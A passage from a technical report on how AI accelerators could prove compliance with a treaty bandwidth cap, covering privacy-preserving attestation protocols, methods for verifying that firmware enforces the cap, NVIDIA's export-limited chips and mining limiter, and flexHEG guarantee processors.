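3. The prover sends s = a − c · x = 7 − 15 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11.
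4. The verifier checks that h^s · y^c equals z. Here 2³ · 9³ leaves 13, so the proof passes.

The random value a masks x in the answer. A prover who didn't know x could prepare for one challenge, but would have only a 1 in 11 chance of receiving it. With a 160-bit Q, the chance would be about 1 in 2¹⁶⁰. The record of the exchange reveals nothing about x, because anyone could produce a similar record by choosing c and s first and then calculating a matching z.

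The prover can also compute the challenge itself, as a hash of z and other data such as the regulator's nonce. It can't know the challenge before fixing z, and the nonce shows that the proof is new.

### Proving that a certificate matches

Sadeghi and Stüble suggested in 2004 that a device could prove it had a property certificate without showing the certificate. In 2006, *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation*, by Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, turned this idea into a complete protocol for PCs with a TPM. The certifier examines a configuration cs and signs the pair (cs, p), where p is a number that stands for the property. It then stays offline.

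The certificate consists of three numbers, A, e and v, that satisfy

Z = A^e · R₀^cs · R₁^p · S^v mod n.

The certifier publishes Z, R₀, R₁, S and n. It keeps secret the two primes whose product is n, because it needs them to calculate A. A check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The security module picks a random r and computes C = g^cs · h^r mod P from its own measurement. It signs C together with the nonce and gives the host C, r and the signature.
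3. The host disguises the certificate. It picks a random w and replaces A with A′ = A · S^w and v with v′ = v − w · e. The changes cancel out, so the disguised certificate still satisfies the equation.
4. The host sends A′, C and the module's signature, with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values of cs, e, v′ and r that satisfy both the certificate equation and the commitment equation.
5. The verifier checks the module's signature and the proof.

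In outline, the two equations in the proof are

Z / R₁^p = A′^e · R₀^cs · S^v′ mod n and C = g^cs · h^r mod P.

The same cs has to satisfy both equations. The certifier's signature ties the first equation to the property, and the module's signature ties the second to the firmware that is running. An operator running release 7.0 therefore couldn't use the certificate for 7.2. The verifier sees the property but not cs, and the disguised certificate looks different each time.

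Chen and colleagues claim two security goals for this protocol. *Unforgeability* means that nobody can produce a valid proof without a genuine module that has the configuration in question. *Unlinkability*, as they use the term, means that the verifier can't work out the configuration from the proof. Their security theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The discrete logarithm problem is hard.
- The *strong RSA* problem is hard. Roughly, nobody who lacks the prime factors of n can take roots modulo n, even if they may choose which root to take.
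- The hash function behaves like a perfectly random function. This is a common idealisation called the *random oracle model*.

This kind of unlinkability doesn't have to hide which chip is answering. The module can sign C with an ordinary key that identifies it or with an anonymous signature, and the rest of the protocol stays the same. A regulator that wants to count chips can require the ordinary key without learning the firmware version.

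The vendor of an AI chip would also have to choose what to put into cs. An NVIDIA report has 64 measurement records, which the chip could hash into one number. But if even one record differed from chip to chip, each chip would have its own cs and would need its own certificate. The vendor would have to leave such records out or report them separately.

### Withdrawn configurations

To let a certifier withdraw its approval, the 2006 protocol includes a *non-revocation proof*, which shows that the hidden configuration is not on a list of withdrawn ones. For each withdrawn configuration csⱼ, the host and the verifier both calculate

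Gⱼ = C / g^csⱼ mod P.

If the chip runs that configuration, the g part cancels and Gⱼ = h^r. Otherwise some power of g is left over. The host can't reveal r to show which is the case, so it picks another random number b and sends

Dⱼ = (h^r / Gⱼ)^b mod P.

It also sends f^r mod P, where f is a third public number, and proves in zero knowledge that it used the same r and b throughout. Dⱼ equals 1 if the configurations match, so the verifier rejects the chip if any Dⱼ is 1.

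In the toy case, suppose configuration 7 is on the list and b = 2. Then G = 8 and D = (9/8)² = 16 modulo 23. The chip passes because D isn't 1. If configuration 4 were on the list, G would be 9 and D would be (9/9)² = 1.

The published version seems to have a flaw when the list has two or more entries. The host uses the same b for the whole list, and the formula for Dⱼ simplifies to g^(b · (csⱼ − cs)). The verifier can divide one D by another, calculate g^b from the result and then test every firmware release it knows. If configuration 9 is also on the toy list, its D is 8. The verifier gets g^b = 9 from 16 and 8, and only configuration 4 fits, because 9^(7 − 4) = 9³ leaves a remainder of 16. Using a different random b for each entry would fix the problem but make the proof longer.

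The protocol also lets the host and the verifier negotiate the list. A regulator free to choose the list could ask for a proof against 7.1 alone, then 7.2, then 7.3, and would learn the release from the proof that failed. It would be safer for the certifier to publish a single list for everyone.

### An agreed list in place of a certifier

Rival states might not trust the same certifier. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol in which the two sides agree beforehand on a list of acceptable configurations. Each side still has to decide whether the firmware on the list has the property, or ask someone it trusts.

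The module again signs a commitment C and gives r to the host. For each configuration csⱼ on the list, both sides calculate yⱼ = C / g^csⱼ mod P, which is the same calculation as for a withdrawn configuration. This time the host wants a match. If the chip runs csⱼ, then yⱼ = h^r, and the host knows the exponent. With the list {4, 7, 9}, the toy case gives these results:

| Configuration on the list | g^cs mod 23 | y = 16 / g^cs mod 23 | Exponent the host received from the module |
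|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 9 | 5, because 9 = 2⁵ mod 23 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | None |
| 9 | 18 | 6 | None |

The protocol treats 9, 8 and 6 as public keys and the exponent 5 as the private key for the first of them. The host then makes a *ring signature*, which proves that the signer has the private key for one of several public keys without revealing which one. It extends the earlier proof about one exponent to the whole list:

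1. The host makes up challenges for the two keys it can't use, say 2 for the key 8 and 7 for the key 6. It also picks a = 7.
2. It calculates z = 2⁷ · 8² · 6⁷ mod 23 = 12.
3. It hashes z with the keys and the regulator's nonce. Suppose the hash gives 3.
4. The three challenges must add up to 3 modulo 11, so the challenge for the key 9 has to be 3 − 2 − 7 = −6, which equals 5.
5. The host answers this challenge with its private key: s = 7 − 5 × 5 = −18, which equals 4 modulo 11.

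The signature consists of the answer 4 and the challenges 5, 2 and 7. The regulator calculates 2⁴ · 9⁵ · 8² · 6⁷ mod 23, gets 12, hashes it the same way and checks that the result equals the sum of the challenges. The host could make up two challenges, but the hash determined the third, and answering that one required a private key. All three challenges look equally random to the regulator.

A group this small is insecure because anyone can find by trial and error that 8 = 2³ and 6 = 2⁹. An operator could then sign for a configuration that its chip doesn't run. The 2008 paper suggests a P of 1,024 bits and a Q of 160 bits, to match the TPMs and the SHA-1 hash function of the time. These sizes are too small today, but the same method works with larger numbers.

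The two security goals have different names here. *Evidence authentication* means that a dishonest host can't pass with a configuration outside the list. Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker's chance of success is at most

q² / 2¹⁶⁰ + the chance of forging a module's signature + the chance of forging a ring signature + the chance of solving the discrete logarithm problem,

where q is the number of times the protocol runs. The first term covers repeated nonces, which would let an operator reuse an old proof. If 10,000 chips ran the protocol once a day for ten years, this term would be about 1 in 10³³. The proof also needs the random oracle model for the ring signature.

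The other goal, *configuration privacy*, means the verifier can do no better than guess which entry on the list the chip has. This holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

### How much work it takes

The security module does little extra work in either protocol. It picks a random number, calculates one commitment and makes one signature, however many configurations are on the list, and the host does the remaining work.

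| Proof | How the host's work grows |
|---|---|
| Certificate proof of 2006 | It stays the same however many configurations the certifier approves |
| Non-revocation proof of 2006 | It grows with the number of withdrawn configurations |
| Ring signature of 2008 | It grows with the number of configurations on the agreed list |

A ring signature for n configurations contains n + 1 numbers. At 20 bytes each, three firmware releases need 80 bytes, and the 60 combinations of firmware, driver and board controller in the earlier example need 1,220 bytes. This overhead shouldn't be an obstacle for AI chips, although it could be for ordinary computers with thousands of possible configurations. Chen and colleagues left open the problem of finding a protocol whose overhead grows more slowly than the list of configurations.

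They also considered a much simpler design. The host gives the module the list and the nonce, and the module compares its measurement with each entry, then signs the list, the nonce and a 1 for a match or a 0 for no match. They preferred the ring signature because a TPM has very little memory. An AI accelerator's security processor could probably handle a list of three hashes, so the simple design may be good enough for a vendor that has to add a new command anyway. A signed commitment is more flexible, because the operator can use it for different proofs or open it later in a dispute.

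### What the regulator can still work out

As with a verification proxy, a pass reveals more when few releases qualify. With three releases on the list, a regulator that guesses a chip's release at random is right a third of the time. It can do better if it knows which releases are popular. Half the chips in the invented fleet run 7.3, so guessing 7.3 for every chip would be right half the time.

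A regulator can also combine several checks to identify the firmware version. If a chip passes with the list {7.1, 7.2} and then with {7.2, 7.3}, and nobody has changed its firmware in between, it must be running 7.2. Chen and colleagues recommend that the host follow a privacy policy that prevents such tests and refuses lists that are too short. But they also suggest letting the verifier select a subset of a list the host proposes, which would let a regulator run these tests.

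Combining checks of different properties can also reveal which firmware release a chip runs. Suppose that releases 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 all have the bandwidth cap but only 7.2 has an approved location check. A chip that proved it had both would have to be running 7.2. The certificate proof has this weakness too if the verifier knows which configurations have certificates. Sadeghi and Stüble pointed out that a verifier who knows which configurations are certified for each property could exclude a configuration by demanding a property it lacks. They therefore wanted the certifier to be able to keep the lists of certified configurations secret, but in a treaty both sides would probably insist on seeing them.

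A certifier could use a zero-knowledge set to keep its list of approved configurations confidential. As *zkSBOM* explains, this method lets someone commit to a set and later prove whether a particular item is in it, without revealing the other items or the size of the set. The method alone still reveals the item being checked, so it would have to be combined with another proof to hide the chip's configuration as well.

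Secrecy also depends on the host, which has both the configuration and r and can therefore reveal them to anyone and prove that they are correct. An operator would normally have no reason to do this, but malware on its computer might do it, and a government could order the operator to hand over r. The protocols also don't prevent a regulator from recognising a release in other ways, for example by how the chip behaves.

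### Group signatures

Sadeghi and Stüble's group-signature design gives each approved configuration its own private key and doesn't need a commitment. The certifier seals each key so that the security module releases it only when the device runs the matching configuration.

Some group-signature schemes let the certifier add and remove members, so it could approve later releases and withdraw approval of release 7.1. Group signatures normally also let a designated party identify who made a signature. This could be useful in a dispute, but that party could also identify the firmware release behind every proof it saw.

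Counting chips would be harder than with a commitment, because a group signature doesn't identify the chip. If the regulator also asked for a signature with the chip's own key, an operator could get that signature from a chip running 7.0 and the group signature from another chip running 7.2. To prevent this, the same chip would have to make both signatures and bind them together. The certifier's key would also have to stay inside the security processor, since an operator who copied it could keep using it after installing different firmware.

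### Proofs about ordinary reports

TPMs in 2008 had no command to create and sign a commitment to their own configuration. Chen and colleagues said a firmware change would be enough to add one, because TPMs could already do all the necessary calculations. The host couldn't make the commitment itself, because nothing would stop it from committing to firmware it wasn't running.

Newer proof systems can work without the new command. A *zk-SNARK* is a short zero-knowledge proof that a computation gave a certain result, and the computation can include checking a signature. Arfaoui, Jacques and colleagues, in *Towards a Privacy-preserving Attestation for Virtualized Networks*, use one with an unmodified TPM. The TPM signs an ordinary exact report, which the host keeps and does not show to the verifier. The host then proves that it has a report with a valid TPM signature and the right nonce, and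 that the configuration in the report is on an approved list.

Their system is for mobile networks, where several customers share a machine and the network operator doesn't want to show them how it has configured the machine. They implemented the system and report that it is fast enough for real use. It has the same guessing problem as the older protocols: if a list has n equally likely configurations, a guess has a 1 in n chance of being right.

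The TPM can also answer several customers at once. The host puts all their nonces into a *vector commitment*, a commitment to a list of values that the host can open one at a time. The TPM then signs this commitment in place of a single nonce. Each customer can check that its own nonce is included without learning about the others. Several treaty partners could check an AI chip with a single report in the same way.

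For an NVIDIA GPU, the operator's computer would have to prove that

1. the certificates lead from NVIDIA's root certificate to the chip's attestation key, and NVIDIA has revoked none of them,
2. that key signed a report containing the regulator's nonce, and
3. the measurements in the report match a configuration on the approved list.

The chip's device identity could stay public so that the regulator can count chips. The attestation key and its certificate would have to stay secret, because both depend on the firmware. Proving the property this way is more complicated than it is for a TPM, and nobody seems to have published such a proof for any GPU.

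Many zk-SNARKs also need a *trusted setup*, which produces the public data for making and checking proofs. Anyone who kept the secret values from the setup could forge proofs for uncapped chips. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, in *From Interaction to Independence*, note that several parties can carry out the setup together. In a treaty, each side could contribute a secret and then delete it. With a suitable method, the setup would be safe as long as one side was honest. The regulator would also have to inspect the exact statement the system proves. If the statement left out the nonce, for example, an operator could reuse an old report forever.

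Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh designed zRA, a protocol for small connected devices. The manufacturer commits in advance to each device's correct answers to future challenges and later publishes one challenge for all devices. Each device proves that it knows the correct answer, and anyone can check the proof without contacting the manufacturer. The proof stays the same size however many devices there are. Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh tested the device's part of the protocol on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer. For AI chips, the main attraction would be that every treaty partner could check the same proof, but the manufacturer would have to know each chip's configuration beforehand. *PIRANHAS* (Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work to attest groups of devices.

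zRA uses a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that ends in a single value called the root. To show that an item is in the tree, a prover needs only one hash for each level, which means ten hashes for 1,000 items. If the approved configurations were in such a tree, a zk-SNARK could prove that the hidden one is among them with far less work than a proof that goes through the whole list.

Protected hardware can also replace a mathematical proof. Imamura uses the idea of a *Confidential Computing Proof*, in which a program with public code runs in a protected part of a processor, checks secret data and returns a signed statement about them. Such a program could read a GPU's exact report and sign only "approved", much like a verification proxy in a protected virtual machine. It would avoid the computation needed for a zk-SNARK but would be as vulnerable to stolen Intel keys as the proxy. A zk-SNARK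 made on the operator's computer doesn't require trust in that computer's hardware.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and factor n. An operator with one could open a Pedersen commitment to any configuration and forge the certifier's signature, so neither protocol would be safe for new checks.

The 2008 protocol's commitment and ring signature hide the configuration even from someone with unlimited computing power, so a rival state that stored the proofs couldn't use a quantum computer to learn the firmware versions years later. The 2006 non-revocation proof doesn't offer this protection, because a quantum computer could calculate r from f^r, remove h^r from the commitment and compare the result with each known release.

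*A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020), which covers research up to 2020, includes a 2019 scheme based on *lattices*, a branch of mathematics in which some problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers. The scheme performs *direct anonymous attestation*, which hides the identity of the security module but not its configuration. A regulator would need nearly the opposite, a known chip with a hidden configuration. According to the survey, the scheme also has no way to revoke a compromised module. The chip's own signature would have to withstand quantum computers as well, because an operator who could forge it could sign a commitment to any firmware.

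### Can any AI chip do this today?

There is no public evidence that an AI chip can sign a commitment to its own measurements. NVIDIA's GPUs sign the measurements rather than commitments to them, and even the PAL\*M prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues gives its verifier ordinary measurements.

A vendor might be able to add the function with a firmware update, as Chen and colleagues expected for TPMs. The GPU's security processor already produces signatures, but NVIDIA hasn't published enough to show whether its firmware could also compute commitments. Both the new report and the attestation key's certificate would have to leave out anything that identifies the firmware.

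A zk-SNARK about the existing report would need no change to the chip, so an operator or a research group could try it without the vendor's help. But like a signed commitment, it could prove only facts about what the chip measures, which may not include the cap.

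## How can anyone check that certified firmware enforces the property?

A valid measurement shows which firmware a chip loaded, and a valid property certificate shows that a certifier signed a statement about that firmware. The chip could still exceed its bandwidth cap, either because the certifier overlooked a flaw or because something changed after startup. Before signing, a certifier therefore needs evidence of how the firmware and hardware behave together.

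Suppose the invented accelerator works like this. Each of its twelve ports has a register that holds an allowed rate rᵢ for both directions combined. A circuit in the port holds data back once the port has used up its allowance for the past millisecond. The host can ask the firmware to move allowance from one port to another, and the firmware has to make sure that

r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂ ≤ 400 GB/s.

### Reading and analysing the code

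In a source review, experts would read the firmware's source code, find every place where it changes an allowance, and check that the code adds up all twelve values first. Reviewers are good at spotting commands that shouldn't exist, such as a leftover test function that lifts the cap. They can more easily miss flaws that depend on timing, because each piece of code can look correct on its own. If the allowances add up to 350 GB/s and two of the chip's processors each handle a request for another 50 GB/s at the same moment, both may read 350, approve their requests, and together bring the total to 450.

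The reviewers also have to compile the source themselves and confirm that the result has the same hash as the firmware on the chip. Otherwise they may have reviewed a different version from the one the vendor ships.

On a GPU, just finding the relevant code could take a long time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processor cores. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip and reportedly has access to everything in it. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to this processor. They found that encryption protects the contents of the commands, but someone who controls the host might still be able to reorder, repeat or drop them. A certifier would therefore have to consider sequences of commands as well as single ones.

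Static analysis uses a program to examine code without running it. It can cover every path through the code, and it can work on compiled firmware, the only form in which NVIDIA distributes much of its GPU software. But it can raise false alarms. Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer every question about what other programs do, so practical tools warn when they can't rule out a violation. A simple tool that tracked each allowance separately would find that each can range from 0 to 100 GB/s and warn that the total could reach 1,200 GB/s, even if the firmware never let it exceed 400. A better tool would track the sum, usually with hints from an engineer.

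### Proving the cap

Formal verification produces a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that code meets its specification. A proof of the invented cap might start from these statements:

1. At startup, the allowances add up to at most 400 GB/s.
2. If they do so before a command, they also do so after it, whatever the command and its arguments.
3. Nothing except the verified code can write to the twelve registers.
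4. No port ever moves more than its allowance in any millisecond.

An engineer can prove the statements about startup and commands from the code, and together they cover every possible sequence of commands. The statements about the registers and the port circuits have to come from a *hardware model*, a mathematical description of how the chip works. If the model is wrong, the chip can break the cap even if the proof has no errors.

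Even these four statements aren't enough. Suppose eight ports have an allowance of 50 GB/s each. At their full speed of 100 GB/s, they use up a millisecond's allowance in half a millisecond and together move 0.4 GB. If the host then moves the whole allowance to the other four ports, those can move another 0.2 GB in the remaining half millisecond. The chip has moved 0.6 GB in one millisecond, although the allowances never added up to more than 400 GB/s. The firmware could prevent this by waiting a millisecond between lowering one allowance and raising another. An engineer who tried to prove the full property, rather than just the limit on the sum, would discover the problem.

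The best-known proof of this kind, published in 2009, concerns seL4, a small operating system kernel. It covered about 8,700 lines of C code and took about 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof established that the C code follows its specification for all inputs, but it assumed that the compiler, the startup code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. A proof of a bandwidth cap that made the same assumptions would leave some of the most important parts unverified.

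Petrie and Aarne write that NVIDIA also appears to have formally verified the security logic on its GPUs' small processors, and cite an article about its use of SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs. They don't mention what the proofs establish or how much code they cover. Engineers often use SPARK to rule out errors such as writing outside the intended memory. Ruling out such errors makes firmware harder to break into, but doesn't show that it enforces a cap.

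### Testing real chips

Fuzzing means sending a chip huge numbers of random or malformed commands and watching for a violation. One violation is enough to refuse a certificate, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. The 1,588 command types that Gu and colleagues decoded allow about 4 billion sequences of three commands. Trying them all at 1,000 per second would take 46 days, even without varying the arguments. A single 32-bit argument has about 4.3 billion possible values, and if only one of them lifted the cap, random testing would probably miss it. Better fuzzers detect when a test reaches new code and build further tests from it, but they need an emulator or specially prepared firmware.

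The certifier can also connect the chip to others, push as much data as possible through all twelve ports at once and count the bytes. Like fuzzing on a real chip, this test includes the effects of undocumented hardware. The counters must be beyond the firmware's control and precise enough to check the traffic in each millisecond. The result covers only what the chip did during the test, so a command that nobody tried could still lift the cap.

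Firmware might also recognise the test and behave differently. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass tests they should have failed. Surprise measurements on chips in normal use would make this harder. If 1% of the 10,000 chips in the invented fleet exceeded the cap, testing 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one that did.

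The checks differ in what they assume about the hardware and what access they need:

| Check | Assumption about undocumented hardware | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | The vendor's description of the registers and links is complete and correct | Source code for every processor that can affect the links, build tools and hardware documents |
| Static analysis | The tool's list of relevant registers is complete | Source code or readable compiled firmware, plus hardware documents |
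| Formal proof | The hardware behaves like the model | Source code, the detailed hardware design and engineers who understand both |
| Fuzzing | The tested chip behaves like the others and has no trigger that the tests miss | A chip and its command interface, preferably with an emulator |
| Traffic measurement | The test reaches the chip's highest possible traffic and covers every port | Working chips, their links and independent counters |

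A certifier would do best to combine several of these methods. For example, measurements can expose errors in the hardware model, and a proof can cover commands that nobody thought to test. Vendors are unlikely to hand over source code and chip designs freely, but they might allow an examination in a sealed environment that releases only the result.

### Fuses, firmware and drivers

How much the certifier has to check also depends on what imposes the cap:

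| Where the cap is | Who could lift it later | What the certifier has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Only someone who can physically alter the chip, if the design is sound | Whether the links obey the fuses and whether any firmware can override them |
| Signed firmware | The vendor, with a new release | Each release and every command that might affect the cap |
| Driver on the host | Whoever controls the host, unless the chip or the host rejects other drivers | The driver, the host's attestation and what the chip does without that driver |

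Fuses leave the least to check, but nobody could raise the cap on existing chips if a treaty later allowed more bandwidth. If capped and uncapped chips ran identical firmware, a firmware hash could not tell them apart, and the regulator would need a measurement of the fuses or a reliable way to identify the chip model.

If the cap is in signed firmware, the vendor can at least repair flaws on chips it has already sold. A cap in the driver is the weakest of the three because the operator controls the host.

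### Slower links for export: the A800 and H800

NVIDIA has already sold AI chips with a bandwidth cap to comply with a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule restricted sales to China of chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions and all connections to other chips except memory. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* explains that a chip also had to reach a threshold for computing performance. Because of the words "programmable to have", a seller could not avoid the rule by adding a limit that customers could switch off.

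NVIDIA responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with slower links: a Chinese distributor's specification listed 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. NVIDIA told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the US limit, according to Euronews (2022). A spokesperson attributed this to the hardware in AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. This would fit fuses or some other permanent change to the chip, but NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published the mechanism. It also declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip. A buyer could measure the speed of an A800's links, but had to take NVIDIA's word that no command would raise it.

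The 400 GB/s in the specification seems to refer only to NVLink. The A800's PCIe connection to the host adds about 64 GB/s in both directions combined, for a total of about 464 GB/s. This is well below the US threshold, but a chip like this would exceed the invented cap, which also covers the host port.

The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with about half the NVLink bandwidth according to Petrie and Aarne. Public accounts don't seem to explain how NVIDIA imposed that limit either. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, using about an eighth as many GPUs as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. DeepSeek overlapped calculation and communication during training, which made the slower links less of a problem. The cap could therefore have worked as intended on every chip without preventing DeepSeek from training a leading model.

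By that time, the US had stopped relying on link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the earlier criteria with ones based on computing performance. Fortune (2023) described the change as an attempt to stop NVIDIA from selling modified chips under new names.

### The mining limiter that NVIDIA switched off

In 2021, NVIDIA roughly halved the speed at which its new RTX 3060 graphics card could mine Ethereum, to keep cryptocurrency miners from buying all the cards before gamers could. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes the limiter as a combination of changes to the hardware, the BIOS and the driver. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes a description of it as a "secure handshake" between the three.

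Then NVIDIA published a driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, cards with this driver could mine at full speed. NVIDIA's head of public relations for its gaming products told TechRadar that the driver had accidentally included code for internal development (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites already had copies.

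The driver was genuine, so a check that every component came from NVIDIA would have passed. A property certificate could have exposed the problem if it had named the exact driver version and the attestation had covered the driver. But today's GPU reports leave out the kernel driver, so if the missing code belonged there, the report would have looked the same with or without the limiter. A safer design would keep the limit on whenever the driver's part of it is missing.

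### A smaller processor to check

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG) would remove the need to trust all of a GPU's firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal, which builds on an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned this report and the technical one by Petrie and Aarne.

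The central part is a *guarantee processor*, a small separate processor that checks how the accelerator is working and can block its use. A secure enclosure around both would either show signs of any attempt to open it or disable the accelerator in response. In the version that best suits a bandwidth cap, the guarantee processor is an *interlock*, so all data to and from the accelerator has to pass through it.

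An interlock on the invented chip could count the bytes at all twelve ports and hold back anything above 0.4 GB in a millisecond. The cap would then hold even if the accelerator's own firmware were buggy or malicious. The certifier would have to check the guarantee processor, its firmware and the enclosure, and confirm that no connection bypassed them. Petrie and Aarne expect the guarantee processor to be easier to audit than an accelerator because it is smaller and simpler, depends less on high performance, and could have a public design without revealing the accelerator maker's secrets.

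A public design doesn't prove that the factory built what the design shows. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design. Alternatively, each accelerator could have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and decide by majority vote. However, with more processors, a single compromised one might have more opportunity to sabotage the accelerator.

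Petrie and Aarne consider the network interface controller the most promising place for outside developers to put the guarantee processor. This component connects a server's accelerators to the wider network, and data centres can already replace it with another manufacturer's model. But on an H100, NVLink bypasses this controller and can carry up to 900 GB/s, compared with 128 GB/s over the PCIe route to the network. A guarantee processor in the controller could therefore cap traffic between servers, but not NVLink traffic between GPUs in the same server. Capping all twelve ports would probably require the chip manufacturer's help.

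### Cost and readiness

Petrie and Aarne envisage a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and estimate the work as follows:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing methods to make a tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study existing processors and design an open-source guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Record and verify what the accelerators compute | About 24 |
| Check those records automatically against rules | 14 or more |

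This totals 52 to 92 person-years, or somewhat more, before anyone combines the parts into a working system. Most of the planned software is for complicated rules, such as limits on the computation that goes into a model. A simple bandwidth cap could work without that software, so the enclosure and the processor, at 14 to 54 person-years, would be most of the work apart from integration.

If the system is straightforward to integrate, Petrie and Aarne think it could be deployed in two to four years, through firmware updates or by adding parts to existing machines. Otherwise, chip designers would have to build it into new accelerators, which would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in leading AI development. In April 2025, they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. A prototype that monitored power use from outside the accelerator existed at the time.

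The enclosure may be the hardest part to get right. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best existing enclosures, though they don't know how much it would cost per device. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. It makes repairs difficult, and hardware can fail often during training. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. A sealed unit could include spare accelerators, but that works better with some network layouts than with others.

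The original vision went further and called for devices that would enforce agreed rules without any software bugs and never have to report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues consider key parts of this infeasible for now. They argue that nobody could justify trusting a technology that much before it is widely used, and they expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections. The cap would therefore still need checking on a smaller processor, although it would be easier to check there.

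### Changes after startup

A certifier has to examine every way of changing the chip after it has taken its measurements. NVIDIA's GPUs already protect against one such change. The driver places the GPU System Processor's main firmware in ordinary memory on the host. Gu and colleagues report that the GPU copies this firmware into its own memory before checking the signature. If the GPU checked the signature first, the host could swap the firmware before the GPU copied it.

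The hardware settings are a bigger concern, especially outside confidential mode. Gu and colleagues report that in normal mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. When the researchers scanned the register space, roughly 333,000 locations (about 8%) returned a value in normal mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. Some of the locations readable in normal mode may have other protections, but a certifier would have to find out which ones affect the links. A regulator that wanted to spare operators from encrypting all their traffic would still need the firewall that comes with confidential mode, or something like it.

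A flexHEG interlock could enforce the cap continuously, so a changed setting inside the accelerator wouldn't matter. But the guarantee processor's own firmware can change too. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if a minimum number of designated parties, such as three of five treaty members, have signed it. This would prevent a single vendor from removing the cap by mistake, as NVIDIA did with its mining limiter, provided the other signatories examined the update carefully.

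Operators could also choose not to install a necessary update. To prevent this, the guarantee processor could stop the accelerator unless it regularly received a new licence, each specifying a minimum firmware version. With three-month licences, an operator could keep using a flawed version for up to three months. Shorter licences would shorten this period but create more work. Whoever issued the licences could also shut the chips down. Petrie and Aarne discuss limiting this power with a permanent set of minimum rights, such as always letting the accelerator run at reduced speed. But nobody could fix a flaw in those permanent rules without the operator's cooperation.

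### When every chip complies but the system doesn't

A cap on each link or chip doesn't hold a group of chips to the same cap. Suppose 64 chips form an authorised group under the 1 GB/s proposal that Ansari describes. If each chip enforced that limit only on its own outside link, the group could exchange 64 GB/s with devices outside it. To keep the whole group below 1 GB/s, each chip could get a fixed share of about 16 MB/s, or all outside traffic could pass through one device that counts it. A fixed share is easier to check but wastes capacity when some chips have nothing to send.

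Petrie and colleagues want to use a similar limit to identify harmless clusters. A small group of chips with little bandwidth to the outside could be allowed to run almost anything, because it would be of little use in a larger cluster. This would require evidence of how the chips are connected, which separate reports from each chip don't provide.

Guarantee processors could supply that evidence by controlling who can read the data:

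1. The operator declares which devices will send data to one another.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send to the devices on its list, optionally with a limit on bandwidth or time.
3. The authority returns an approval and the recipients' public keys.
4. The sending processor creates a key for its data and encrypts that key so that only the approved recipients can use it.

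An unauthorised accelerator could receive the encrypted data but couldn't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. However, each sender uses the same key for all its recipients, so someone who broke into one recipient could read or forge data from every device that sends to it.

Even with verified connections, an operator might divide a large project into parts that each obey the rules. Petrie and colleagues give the example of *mixture-of-experts* systems, in which several neural networks each specialise in certain inputs. If the operator trained these networks on separate groups of chips, the groups would need little communication, and no group could easily detect that its network belonged to a larger system. A regulator could compensate by setting stricter limits, since smaller networks would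 probably make the system less capable. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that developers report basic information about their training runs, so that a regulator can look for signs of a divided project, such as many similar runs at the same time.

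## Who should certify that a firmware version has the property?

Checking that firmware enforces a bandwidth cap takes source code, hardware documents and a lot of expert time. Most countries that rely on the result will not do this work themselves, so they have to decide whose signature to accept on a property certificate. The signer could be the chip vendor, a government laboratory, an accredited private laboratory or a body of several states. Two parties could also agree on a list of firmware versions without using a common certifier.

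### The candidates

The vendor already has the source code and could sign a certificate on the day of a release. But it has a motive to loosen restrictions because it earns more from faster chips, and it could also remove one by accident, as NVIDIA did with its mining limiter. The vendor's signature might satisfy a domestic regulator that can fine the company, but it would do little to reassure a country that suspects the vendor's government of ordering false certificates.

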